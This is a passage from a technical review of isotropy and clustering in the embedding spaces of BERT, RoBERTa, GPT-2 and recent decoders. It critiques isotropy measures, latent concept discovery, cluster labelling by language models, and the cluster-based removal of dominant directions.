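In practice, u ranges only over the main directions calculated from the data. A score of 1 means F is the same in all of them, and a score near 0 means F is very different in at least one. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Clusters | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
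| 3 | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.125 | 0.453 |
| 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

With 20 clusters, the score rises to 0.26 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa, while GPT-2's stays close to 0. Rajaee and Pilehvar describe BERT and RoBERTa as almost isotropic here, which is generous for BERT's 0.26. Much of the rise comes from subtracting the overall average, the only change made in the one-cluster case. This multiplies BERT's score by about 200 and RoBERTa's by more than 5,000. Dividing the vectors into 20 clusters multiplies the scores by a further 26 and 40, respectively.

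That further rise is weaker evidence of real clusters than it seems, because splitting almost any elongated set of points with k-means and centring each part makes the set rounder. For example, a single bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 along one axis and 1 along the other, has no gaps and a score of 0.22. With k = 2, k-means cuts the cloud in half across its long axis, and centring each half raises the score to 0.72. A useful control would apply the same procedure to random vectors with the same covariance as BERT's but no clusters. BERT's rise would show that its clusters matter only if it were larger than the rise for the random vectors.

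### Two opposite results for GPT-2

Rajaee and Pilehvar's result for GPT-2 contradicts that of Cai and colleagues, who had found GPT-2 isotropic within clusters. The two studies used different measures. Cai and colleagues relied on average cosine similarity, which can be near 0 even if all the vectors lie on one line through the origin. If half of a large set of vectors lie on each side of the origin, pairs on the same side have a cosine of 1 and pairs on opposite sides have a cosine of −1, so the average is about 0. Rajaee and Pilehvar's plot of GPT-2 after centring each cluster shows this kind of pattern, with the vectors spread along a horizontal line.

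The partition score detects the line, but it also depends on the length of the vectors. Tripling the length of every vector in the bell-shaped cloud leaves the cloud's shape unchanged but lowers its score from 0.22 to about 0.000001. GPT-2's vectors contain some very large numbers. Rudman and colleagues found entries between −32 and 198 in the average vector for one collection of Wikipedia text. Scores as low as 10⁻⁴⁷ may therefore reflect the size of these numbers as well as the shape of GPT-2's clusters.

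IsoScore, the measure that Rudman and colleagues propose, avoids both problems. It first uses principal component analysis to find the variance λᵢ along each of the n main directions. The remaining steps reduce to two formulas:

D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

IsoScore = (D − 1) / (n − 1)

D is the effective number of dimensions the vectors use. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, D is k. The bell-shaped cloud has variances of 4 and 1, so D is 25 / 17, or 1.47, and its IsoScore is 0.47 at any scale. The table compares the three measures on simple arrangements in a space with many dimensions.

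| Arrangement | Average cosine | Partition score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around the origin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball far from the origin | Near 1 | Near 0 | 1 |
| Line centred on the origin | 0 | Near 0 if long, near 1 if short | 0 |

IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer of the four models that Rudman and colleagues tested, including BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2's vectors varied almost entirely along a single direction. Unlike the cosine measure, IsoScore showed no clear decline in isotropy from early to late layers. Rudman and colleagues suspect that some earlier cosine results were noisy because they were based on as few as 1,000 pairs of words. But a cosine lies between -1 and 1, so the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03, too small to explain large differences.

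These scores are for whole layers. Computing IsoScore after centring each cluster would better measure GPT-2's local isotropy. Until then, Rajaee and Pilehvar's reading is more convincing than the earlier one, although the exact size of their scores means little. Their plot shows an elongated shape, which is compatible with a near-zero average cosine.

### Whether clusters rule out isotropy

Mickus and Attieh make the stronger claim that a set of vectors cannot be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters. They argue that a high silhouette score requires large distances between groups and small distances within them, while isotropy requires all distances to be large. Both can be maximized only if no two vectors share a label. They add that a linear classifier works best when all vectors with the same label collapse to a point, as in neural collapse, so training a classifier should make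 vectors less isotropic.

They tested this by training classifiers on four tasks, two with sentence embeddings and two with word2vec, and adjusting the input vectors themselves over 1,000 steps. As training progressed, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell. The table gives the correlation between the two measures in each task.

| Task | Items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 10,662 | −0.81 |
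| Inference between two sentences | 9,842 | −0.88 |
| Part of speech | 11,462 | −0.95 |
| Broad WordNet category | 2,275 | −0.98 |

These correlations show that isotropy fell as clusters formed in these tasks, but not that it must fall whenever clusters form. Each correlation compares two quantities over the course of the same training, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation.

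Vectors can be perfectly isotropic and still form very clear clusters. Suppose four tight clusters of equal size, each equally spread in both directions, are centered at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Ignoring the small spread within clusters, the horizontal coordinates are 1, −1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.5. The vertical coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated with the horizontal ones, so D is 2 and IsoScore is 1, its maximum. The nearest clusters are √2, or about 1.41, apart. If members of a cluster are 0.1 apart on average, the silhouette is about (1.41 − 0.1) / 1.41, or 0.93.

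The error in the proof comes from a simplification. IsoScore depends on the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones:

cosine = Σ λᵢ / (√n × ‖λ‖)

Isotropy depends only on the relative sizes of the variances when its formula includes ‖λ‖, the length of the list of variances. Shrinking all four clusters in the example reduces the total variance slightly and leaves the two directions equal. Mickus and Attieh drop ‖λ‖ and keep only the sum of the variances, which grows whenever vectors move apart in any direction. This is why isotropy seems to require large distances within clusters.

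A weaker version of the claim is still correct. The centroids of k clusters span at most k − 1 dimensions. If the clusters are so tight that almost all the variance lies between them, the highest possible score is therefore:

maximum IsoScore = (k − 2) / (n − 1)

When every point sits at its cluster's centroid, the maximum IsoScore depends on the number of clusters and dimensions. In 768 dimensions, it is 0 with two clusters, only 0.02 with 20, and 1 with 769. The sentiment task had two labels in 384 dimensions, so perfect clustering would have required an IsoScore of 0. The other tasks also had far fewer labels than dimensions. Neural collapse produces equally spaced centroids, which reach the maximum score for any number of classes, so a fully collapsed space with one more class than dimensions would be perfectly isotropic.

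Even with few clusters, isotropy conflicts with tight clusters and high silhouettes, but it allows gaps between clusters. Suppose vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 768 dimensions, and two equal groups differ along just one of them. On that dimension, the groups' centres are at −0.87 and 0.87, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.75 between the groups plus 0.25 within them, for a total of 1, so the space is perfectly isotropic. The centres are also about 3.5 standard deviations apart, enough for a clear dip in density between the groups. But the average silhouette is only about 0.001, because the other 767 dimensions add about the same large distance to every pair of vectors.

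Language models form enough clusters by word form to allow isotropy, since there are tens of thousands of word forms and far fewer dimensions. The clusters' unequal sizes are a bigger obstacle. If the two horizontal clusters in the counterexample contain 90% of the vectors, the variances become 0.9 and 0.1, and IsoScore falls from 1 to 0.22. Frequent words could have a similar effect in real text.

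An embedding space has many more dimensions than there are parts of speech, entity types or senses of a single word. If differences between these groups accounted for most of the variance, the space would have to be anisotropic. Parts of speech, at least, seem unlikely to account for that much. In the decoders that Houghton and colleagues studied, the shared difference between nouns and verbs made up only 1% to 3% of the variation. Anisotropy in such models must come mainly from something else, such as word frequency or rogue dimensions.

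## Using clusters to describe what a model represents

Clustering, unlike a probe, needs no list of categories in advance. Researchers group the vectors first, then look for what the members of each group have in common. The result can be an inventory of the distinctions a model makes, including some that no linguist would have thought to test. Researchers call this method latent concept discovery and call each cluster a concept.

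### A thousand clusters from BERT

Later work followed the approach that Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the smaller BERT, averaged the vectors for the pieces of each split word, and used Ward's method to group the vectors at each layer into 1,000 clusters. Ward's method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they kept only about 210,000 of the five million word occurrences. They dropped closed-class words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times.

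Without this filter, many clusters would probably consist almost entirely of one frequent word. With at most ten occurrences per word form, 210,000 occurrences include at least 21,000 forms, and a cluster of average size, 210 occurrences, contains at least 21. The clusters therefore had to combine different words, but they reveal little about how BERT represents common words.

Three people examined a random sample of 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87%) meaningful. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any property, from being the name of an ice hockey team to beginning with "anti". Of the 174 labels they used, 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling or capitalisation, 10 word structure and one position in the sentence.

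Many of the clusters were finer than standard categories. An entity tagger would label all athletes as persons, but BERT's clusters separated baseball players from soccer players. Decimal numbers formed two neighbouring clusters, one for percentages and one for sums of money. It's hard to say how much of this depends on context, since static vectors would also group many athletes together. Having the same people judge clusters of word2vec vectors would give a baseline for the 87%.

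Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's members had the same tag. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% a pattern of capitalisation. No other scheme matched more than 10%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share matching a part of speech rose to 50%, so some clusters had failed to match only because they mixed tags such as those for different verb forms.

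### How the mix changes with depth

People labelled clusters only from the last layer, so the evidence on other layers comes from automatic matching. Clusters of words that share a string of letters are most common among the starting vectors and become rarer with each layer. Dalvi and colleagues attribute them to the tokeniser, which gives such words some of the same pieces. Clusters based on suffixes are most common in the lower-middle layers. Clusters that match parts of speech and phrase types are rare at first and common in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appear only near the last layer.

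According to the paper, lower layers capture shallow properties of words and higher layers capture relations of meaning. But matches with WordNet's categories follow the opposite trend. They are frequent among the starting vectors and decline after the middle layers. The labelling method may explain part of this. The researchers looked up WordNet categories by word, so a word had the same categories in every sentence, which favours vectors that context has not yet changed. The part-of-speech tags came from a classifier built on BERT, which uses context and so favours later layers. Repeating the comparison with SemCor's hand-labelled senses would remove this difference.

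### From an inventory to a single prediction

Many methods explain a prediction by highlighting the words that contributed most to it, but a highlight on "trump" doesn't show whether the model treated it as a verb or a name. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) adds this information by showing the cluster that contains the word's vector. In the paper's illustration, some uses of "trump" belong with verbs, others with verbs of a more specific meaning, and others with family names or the names of towers.

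Suppose a model that tags parts of speech labels "trump" as a verb in "The new phone may trump its rivals". The method has four steps:

1. Before looking at this sentence, it clusters the vectors of the training text with Ward's method, using up to 20 occurrences of each word and 400 or 600 clusters.
2. It scores how much each token contributed to the prediction. The technique, integrated gradients, scales the input up from zero in 500 small steps and adds up how strongly each token affects the output along the way. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total. If "trump" had 40% and "may" 15%, it would keep these two.
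3. A logistic regression classifier assigns the vector of each remaining token to a cluster. For "trump", this might be a cluster with "beat" and "outdo".
4. ChatGPT receives the sentence and the cluster's contents and describes what they have in common. It doesn't see the prediction, because in trials it justified whatever label it saw, right or wrong.

When a model classifies whole texts, the most important vector in the last layer usually belongs to a special token that represents the text, so the clusters consist of texts instead of words. In one example, BERT classified a negative film review as positive. The review's cluster contained both praise ("manages to charm") and criticism ("never quite lives up to its promise"), and ChatGPT found no clear relation between the texts. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, the prediction became correct and the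 review moved to a cluster of negative opinions. A mixed cluster may therefore signal an error, though one example can't show how reliably.

Four annotators assessed the explanations for 50 predictions, of which 28 were correct. They found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17 cases, and one of these was among the 22 incorrect predictions, where an explanation would be most useful. The annotators also rated the method as useful as or more useful than two alternatives 89% of the time. All these results are people's opinions of how much they understood. Asking people to guess a hidden prediction from the explanation would test their understanding directly.

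The third step also introduces errors. The researchers set aside a tenth of the clustered vectors and tested whether the classifier assigned them to the right clusters. In BERT's last layer, it did so 84% of the time for the tagging model and 68% for the sentiment model. The right cluster was among its top five predictions 99% and 94% of the time, respectively, so most errors probably involve neighbouring clusters. We would expect such errors if many of the borders cut through continuous regions instead of following gaps.

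### Clusters in decoders

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) replaced Ward's method with k-means, which needs far less memory, and extended the approach to Llama 2. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied k-means to two encoders and a decoder trained on program code. One of the clusters they found grouped the mathematical functions "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow". In all three models, deeper layers had fewer clusters that matched syntactic categories.

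In code, "<" is ambiguous in the way "trump" is, because it can compare two numbers or open a block of PHP. Sharma and colleagues used clusters to explain how the encoder CodeBERT identified a program's language. Three researchers judged that the most important token sufficiently explained the prediction in 24% of cases, and that the cluster did so in a further 37%. They saw both the cluster's contents and a language model's description of it, so the gain isn't due to the cluster alone.

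In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead learn the clusters with a small neural network. The network maps each activation into a new space, replaces it with the nearest of about 400 learned vectors, and is trained to reconstruct the original activation from that vector. Activations replaced by the same vector form a cluster. For half a million activations, this method needed 2.5 GB of memory and k-means needed 17.5 GB. Ward's method needed 229 GB for only 200,000 activations. The new method found clusters of baseball players, English football clubs and words about cancer treatment in the activations of the decoder Qwen2.5-3B on a collection of news articles.

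All these methods assign every vector to a cluster. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and leaves other vectors unassigned. Across nine models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, they found that a median of only 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. If this is right, more than half of the tokens that k-means assigns to clusters in a typical decoder layer don't belong to a dense group.

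But the 45% figure depends on the settings. Each cluster needed at least 50 members in a sample of 100,000 tokens, so a category that made up less than one token in 2,000 could not form a cluster, however compact it was. This makes the figure too low. The researchers also reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP before clustering, which may make the figure too high because UMAP can create gaps that the original space lacks.

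A language model then labelled the clusters in two of the decoders. Clusters based on grammar or word form stayed common through the first half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B's. In later layers, clusters that combined grammar with meaning became more common.

### Labels written by language models

Hand labelling does not scale well. Annotators in the BERT study labelled 279 of the roughly 13,000 clusters across all layers. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT to label clusters. People accepted 90.7% of its labels but considered about a quarter of those imprecise. ChatGPT tended to miss clusters based on grammar. It also labelled 21 of the 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. It may have noticed patterns that people missed, or it may have invented them, and we can't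 tell which from the acceptance rate.

The labels a language model gives to clusters depend on the context and instructions it receives. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o only lists of tokens, it mislabelled "<" as an opening bracket in a cluster where the symbol constrained a type. With code examples and better instructions, 95.8% of its labels were acceptable, and 83.2% of its labels for meaning were better than the human ones. But only one expert judged the labels, and the human ones came from undergraduates.

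Asking a second language model to check the labels doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a cluster whose members share only superficial features can still receive a confident, plausible name, and that a language model shown the same evidence may approve it. The paper's remedy is to compare the automatic name with names that people propose independently from the same evidence. People may also disagree with one another. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), agreement between people was 0.59 when they interpreted clusters from Ward's method and 0.86 when they interpreted groups that the paper's own method learned.

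A better test is whether a label helps someone recognise new members. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes such a test for clusters of whole texts. A language model received the names and descriptions of 64 clusters, then sorted texts it had not seen during labelling. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. The same test on clusters of words would show which of ChatGPT's 21 extra names describe a real pattern.

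Testing a label on other words would help even when people find the label convincing. One BERT cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues labelled it as feminine roles and saw it as a sign of bias, since the sentences didn't mention the workers' gender. "People who look after a household" would fit the same words, and would be the better label if the cluster also included "butler" and "Grandpa".

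### Whether the model uses the cluster

Even an accurate label only describes which vectors lie together, and the model may not use the property they share to make predictions. The usual test is to remove the cluster's centroid from a vector and see whether the output changes. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues subtracted the centroid of the most important cluster from the last-layer vector that RoBERTa uses to classify a text. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

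| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without centroid | Predictions changed | Changed by random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

They conclude that the clusters play a crucial role in the model's decisions. For sentiment and toxicity, a simpler explanation is that subtracting the centroid removes nearly the whole vector. Suppose the vectors in a cluster have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The squared length of what remains after subtraction is then:

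‖x − μ‖² = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

Only 5% of the squared length remains for the classifier to use. If it then gave every text the same label, about half of its predictions would change in a balanced two-label task, close to the 44% and 46% in the table. A random vector is a weak control because, in 768 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the directions the classifier uses. Subtracting the centroid of another cluster with the same label would be a fairer comparison. The loss of length is a weaker explanation for the much smaller effect on inference. The researchers suggest that the relevant information in that task is spread over several clusters.

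Later studies use projection, which removes only the part of the vector that points in the centroid's direction:

x′ = x − (x · μ / ‖μ‖²) μ

This is more precise when a vector lies far from the centroid. But in the tight cluster above, it also removes 95% of the squared length, so it needs the same control.

Yu, Garg and colleagues used projection to compare RoBERTa with two decoders. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction, given as a range across three clustering methods.

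| Task | RoBERTa | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.72–0.73 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 0.48–0.50 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Toxicity | 0.47–0.48 | 0.05–0.12 | 0.16–0.17 |

The effects are much smaller in the decoders, especially Llama. This may be because the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task but only prompted the other two models, rather than because of a difference between encoders and decoders. RoBERTa's last vector is therefore used for a single classification task, while a decoder's is used to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

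The same study includes clusters that looked convincing but had little effect. Three language models acted as judges, ranking the clusters from each method by how well they matched the model's output. For Llama on news topics, the judges strongly preferred the k-means clusters, giving them an average rank of 1.2 out of 3. But removing those clusters changed Llama's confidence by only 0.01, the smallest effect of the three methods. The judges agreed with one another less here than in any other comparison for these three models, and all three effects were small. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a plausible match as evidence that a model uses a cluster.

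Removal from the last layer also tests only the final step of the computation. Testing whether a cluster in a middle layer affects later processing requires intervening at that layer.

### The number of clusters and the corpus

The number of clusters determines how fine the categories are. In the BERT study, annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with their nearest neighbour in Ward's tree. For example, percentages and sums of money would form a single cluster of decimal numbers. People could therefore have named most of the clusters at a coarser level too. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters, one of them based on the silhouette score, but neither gave reliable results.

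Using more clusters can also increase the share that match standard categories. For example, a cluster of 80 nouns and 20 verbs fails the 90% threshold. If the algorithm splits it into four clusters of nouns and one of verbs, all five match, although the vectors are the same. Hawasly and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of standard categories with at least one matching cluster, which doesn't rise when more clusters match a category that already has one.

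The choice of algorithm affects the results even when the number of clusters is fixed. Hawasly and colleagues used k-means and Ward's method to group the same 245,000 vectors, from a BERT model they had trained to tag parts of speech, into 600 clusters. The share of clusters that matched a part of speech at a 95% threshold was 60% for k-means and 48% for Ward's method. Coverage was 60% for both. Clustering more text improved coverage of parts of speech by 8% on average in the last layer of such BERT models and by 26% in Llama 2, so some gaps in an inventory come from the sample rather than the model.

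The clusters found also depend on the kind of text used. BERT's clusters of football players and ice hockey teams came from news, and a corpus of legal documents might not have revealed them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a more serious problem: the apparent meaning of the same part of a model can change with the corpus. The sentences that produced the highest values of one number in BERT's last layer seemed to share a clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any common corpus, and it recommends using several datasets. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the warning to unsupervised methods in general and suggests starting with a small dataset and adding text likely to reveal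 new concepts.

Sharma and colleagues measured how stable clusters are when a program's text changes but its behaviour does not. They compared the clusters before and after each edit by dividing the number of shared members by the number of distinct members in the two clusters combined. Renaming variables gave an average of about 0.67, which for two clusters of 100 tokens means about 80 shared tokens. Reordering statements lowered the figure to as little as 0.53, or about 69 shared tokens. Sharma and colleagues consider the clusters robust, but k-means results also vary with the starting centres. Running k-means on the unedited programs several times with different starting centres would show how much of the change comes from the edits.

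## Removing dominant directions cluster by cluster

Word frequency, tense and sentence structure affect the distance between two contextual embeddings, sometimes more than meaning does. Researchers who want distances to reflect meaning often edit the vectors after extracting them from the model, usually by removing the dominant directions, along which the vectors vary most. They assume that this variation has little to do with meaning.

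### One set of directions for the whole space

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, introduced the edit for static embeddings. They subtract the average of all word vectors from each one, find the top D principal components, and remove every vector's component along them:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x − μ)) uⱼ

Here μ is the average vector, and u₁ to u_D are the principal components, each of length 1. Their rule of thumb is to set D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which gives 3 for the usual 300.

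Removing the strongest directions reverses normal practice, since people who clean up data with principal component analysis usually keep those and discard the weakest. But a word's position along the top two directions was closely related to how common the word was, which has little to do with its meaning. When Mu and Viswanath compared the vectors with seven sets of human ratings of word similarity, the edit improved word2vec's agreement with all seven. They report the same for GloVe, but their figures show a drop from 77.0 to 74.4 on one set, which contains only 65 word pairs.

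### A separate set for each cluster

A direction that dominates the whole space need not dominate any one part of it. Rajaee and Pilehvar therefore apply the edit to contextual embeddings one cluster at a time:

1. Group the vectors with k-means.
2. Subtract each cluster's centroid from its members.
3. Find the top principal components of each cluster separately.
4. Remove each vector's component along the directions found for its own cluster.

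The formula is the same as before, except that μ and the directions now depend on the cluster.

Suppose eight vectors in three dimensions form two clusters. Four verbs lie at (−10, ±4, ±1), where the second coordinate depends on tense and the third on meaning. Four punctuation marks lie at (10, ±1, ±3), where the second coordinate depends on the sentence's topic and the third on its structure. Over all eight vectors, the variances of the three coordinates are 100, 8.5 and 5, so the first global direction runs between the centers of the two clusters.

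| Edit | Verbs | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−10, ±4, ±1) | (10, ±1, ±3) |
| One global direction | (0, ±4, ±1) | (0, ±1, ±3) |
| Two global directions | (0, 0, ±1) | (0, 0, ±3) |
| One direction per cluster | (0, 0, ±1) | (0, ±1, 0) |

Removing one global direction fixes neither cluster, because the verbs keep their tense information and the punctuation marks keep their structural information. Removing a second global direction removes tense from the verbs, but it also erases topic from the punctuation marks and leaves their structural information in place. Removing directions separately for each cluster takes out tense and structure while preserving the verbs' meaning and the punctuation marks' topic information.

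The edit also erases the gap between the clusters. Verbs and punctuation marks were more than 20 apart before the edit and are 1.4 apart afterwards. Verbs with different meanings are then 2 apart. Researchers therefore have to identify the regions in a space before making this edit.

Rajaee and Pilehvar chose the number of clusters and directions by trying values from 5 to 30 on part of the STS-B data described below. BERT did best with 27 clusters and 12 directions removed from each. For global removal, its best setting was 15 directions. GPT-2 did best with 30 directions under both methods, the highest value they tried, so removing more might have helped further.

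### Gains on similarity tests

The main tests use pairs of sentences that people have rated from 0 to 5 for similarity in meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar averaged the word vectors in each sentence and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. The table gives the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for two of the seven collections they used.

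| Collection | Model | Original | Global removal | Cluster-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2013 | BERT | 59.2 | 70.4 | 75.7 |
| STS 2013 | RoBERTa | 56.4 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| STS 2013 | GPT-2 | 30.3 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| STS-B | BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| STS-B | RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| STS-B | GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |

Clustering adds 5.3 points for BERT on STS 2013 but only 0.5 on STS-B. Averaged over all seven collections, global removal raises BERT's score by 7.6 points and clustering adds another 2.0. The pattern is similar for RoBERTa (12.6 and 1.8) and GPT-2 (23.5 and 2.6). Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing dominant directions at all, rather than from finding them separately in each cluster.

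The test closest to word senses is Word-in-Context, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A small classifier trained on BERT's vectors was right 60.0% of the time with the original vectors, 60.7% after global removal and 61.0% after cluster-based removal, so clustering added only 0.3 points. The gain was larger for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where accuracy went from 80.1% to 80.2% and 82.5%. Since a classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, part of such a gain may come from easier training. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that classifiers learned faster from the edited vectors in the two tasks they plotted.

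Mickus and Attieh suggest that similarity ratings benefit most because people's judgements are graded, while separate clusters cause jumps in cosine similarity. The advantage may not carry over to other uses. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out that studies of this kind of edit have mostly tested word similarity, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task.

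### Sentence structure in punctuation

Most of the clusters contained punctuation marks, which have little meaning of their own but a large effect on a sentence's average vector. In "A man is crying.", three of the five tokens are function words or punctuation. If the vector for the full stop mainly reflects sentence structure, the sentence's average will be similar to that of "A woman is dancing.", which has the same structure but a different meaning.

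To test this, Rajaee and Pilehvar took 200 groups of six sentences that shared a structure but differed in meaning. They found the nearest neighbours of full stops, commas, "the" and "of", and measured what share came from the same group. That share fell after they removed each cluster's dominant directions, so those directions contained information about structure.

This doesn't establish that losing structure caused the better similarity scores. Scores on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical also rose, from 38.0 to 40.7, which would be odd if the edit had removed much of the grammar that BERT encodes. Word frequency is another possible explanation. *PromptBERT* (2022) argues that anisotropy is not a key cause of BERT's poor sentence similarities and points to biases in its token embeddings, including a frequency bias. In Rajaee and Pilehvar's plots, words of similar frequency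 lie together before the edit and are more mixed afterwards. A control could leave punctuation and function words out of the sentence average without removing any directions. If the similarity scores rose as much, the edit would mostly be a way of discounting those tokens.

### Tense and sense in verbs

For verbs, Rajaee and Pilehvar compared the effects of tense and meaning directly. They measured the Euclidean distances between occurrences of the same verb, using verbs from SemCor with at least two senses that each occur ten times or more. The table gives the average distances before and after removal.

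| Model | Same tense, same sense | Same tense, other sense | Other tense, same sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, before | 13.44 | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| BERT, after | 10.31 | 10.50 | 10.32 |
| RoBERTa, before | 5.89 | 6.31 | 6.86 |
| RoBERTa, after | 4.78 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| GPT-2, before | 48.82 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| GPT-2, after | 9.32 | 9.53 | 9.49 |

In BERT's original space, verb occurrences with the same sense but different tenses were farther apart (14.87) than those with the same tense but different senses (14.24). Removing the dominant directions from each cluster reversed the order, with distances of 10.32 and 10.50 respectively. The order also reversed in the other two models.

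The reversal happened because the edit weakened the effect of tense more than the effect of sense. Before the edit, a change of tense added 1.43 to the average distance in BERT and a change of sense added 0.80. After it, they added 0.01 and 0.19. The effect of sense fell by about three quarters, while overall distances shrank by only about a quarter, so the reversal doesn't mean that senses became easier to tell apart. Sense differences became smaller even relative to the rest of the variation, which may be one reason why the gain on Word-in-Context was so small.

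Word form may also explain the apparent separation by tense. "Went" and "goes" have different starting vectors, which could keep them apart in later layers. Verbs such as "put" and "cut", whose present and past forms can be identical, would distinguish between the two explanations. If their past and present uses were also far apart before the edit, the difference would have to come from context.

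### English directions in other languages

If dominant directions hold the same kind of information in every language, directions found in English text should be useful in other languages. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, tested this with a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They applied the cluster-based edit twice, once with clusters and directions computed from the test data itself and once with clusters and directions from English.

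| Sentence pairs | Original | Own directions | English directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| Spanish | 64.2 | 70.9 | 65.7 |
| Arabic–English | 10.6 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| Spanish–English | 31.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 |

They conclude that the dominant directions encode similar information across languages. The mixed pairs are weak support for this, because half of their sentences are English and English directions naturally suit those. For pairs entirely in Arabic, English directions produced only 1.0 of the 12.5 points available, and for Spanish pairs 1.5 of 6.7. The overlap between languages is therefore small, at least for this edit, and someone working with a new language or type of text should compute the directions again.

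### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change what the dominant directions represent. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa to predict sentence similarity and then applied the same edits. This table shows correlations on the STS-B development set. Both kinds of removal used 12 directions.

| Edit | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pre-trained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
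|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Subtract overall average | 59.7 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| Subtract cluster centroids | 67.7 | 80.1 | 60.3 | 76.0 |
| Global removal | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Cluster-based removal | 74.0 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 61.0 |

Cluster-based removal raises pre-trained BERT's score by 20 points but lowers fine-tuned BERT's by 20. Fine-tuning on similarity presumably makes meaning the main source of variation in the embeddings, so removing the dominant directions removes information the task needs.

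In the pre-trained columns, subtracting the cluster centroids accounts for 13.6 points of BERT's 19.9-point gain, before any directions are removed. Much of the benefit therefore comes from erasing the differences between clusters. Clustering beats global removal by 4.8 points here, compared with 0.5 points for BERT on STS-B in the first study. The larger figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers chose their settings on this development data.

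The paper claims that fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions. The evidence for this is stronger when directions are removed within clusters than when they are removed globally. Within clusters, fine-tuned BERT scored 75.1 without the 700 weakest of its 768 directions, but only 64.4 without the 12 strongest. The paper cites the model's score of 82.9 after global removal of the 700 weakest, but it scored nearly as well, 82.1, without the 12 strongest, so the remaining 756 directions must contain most of the same information.

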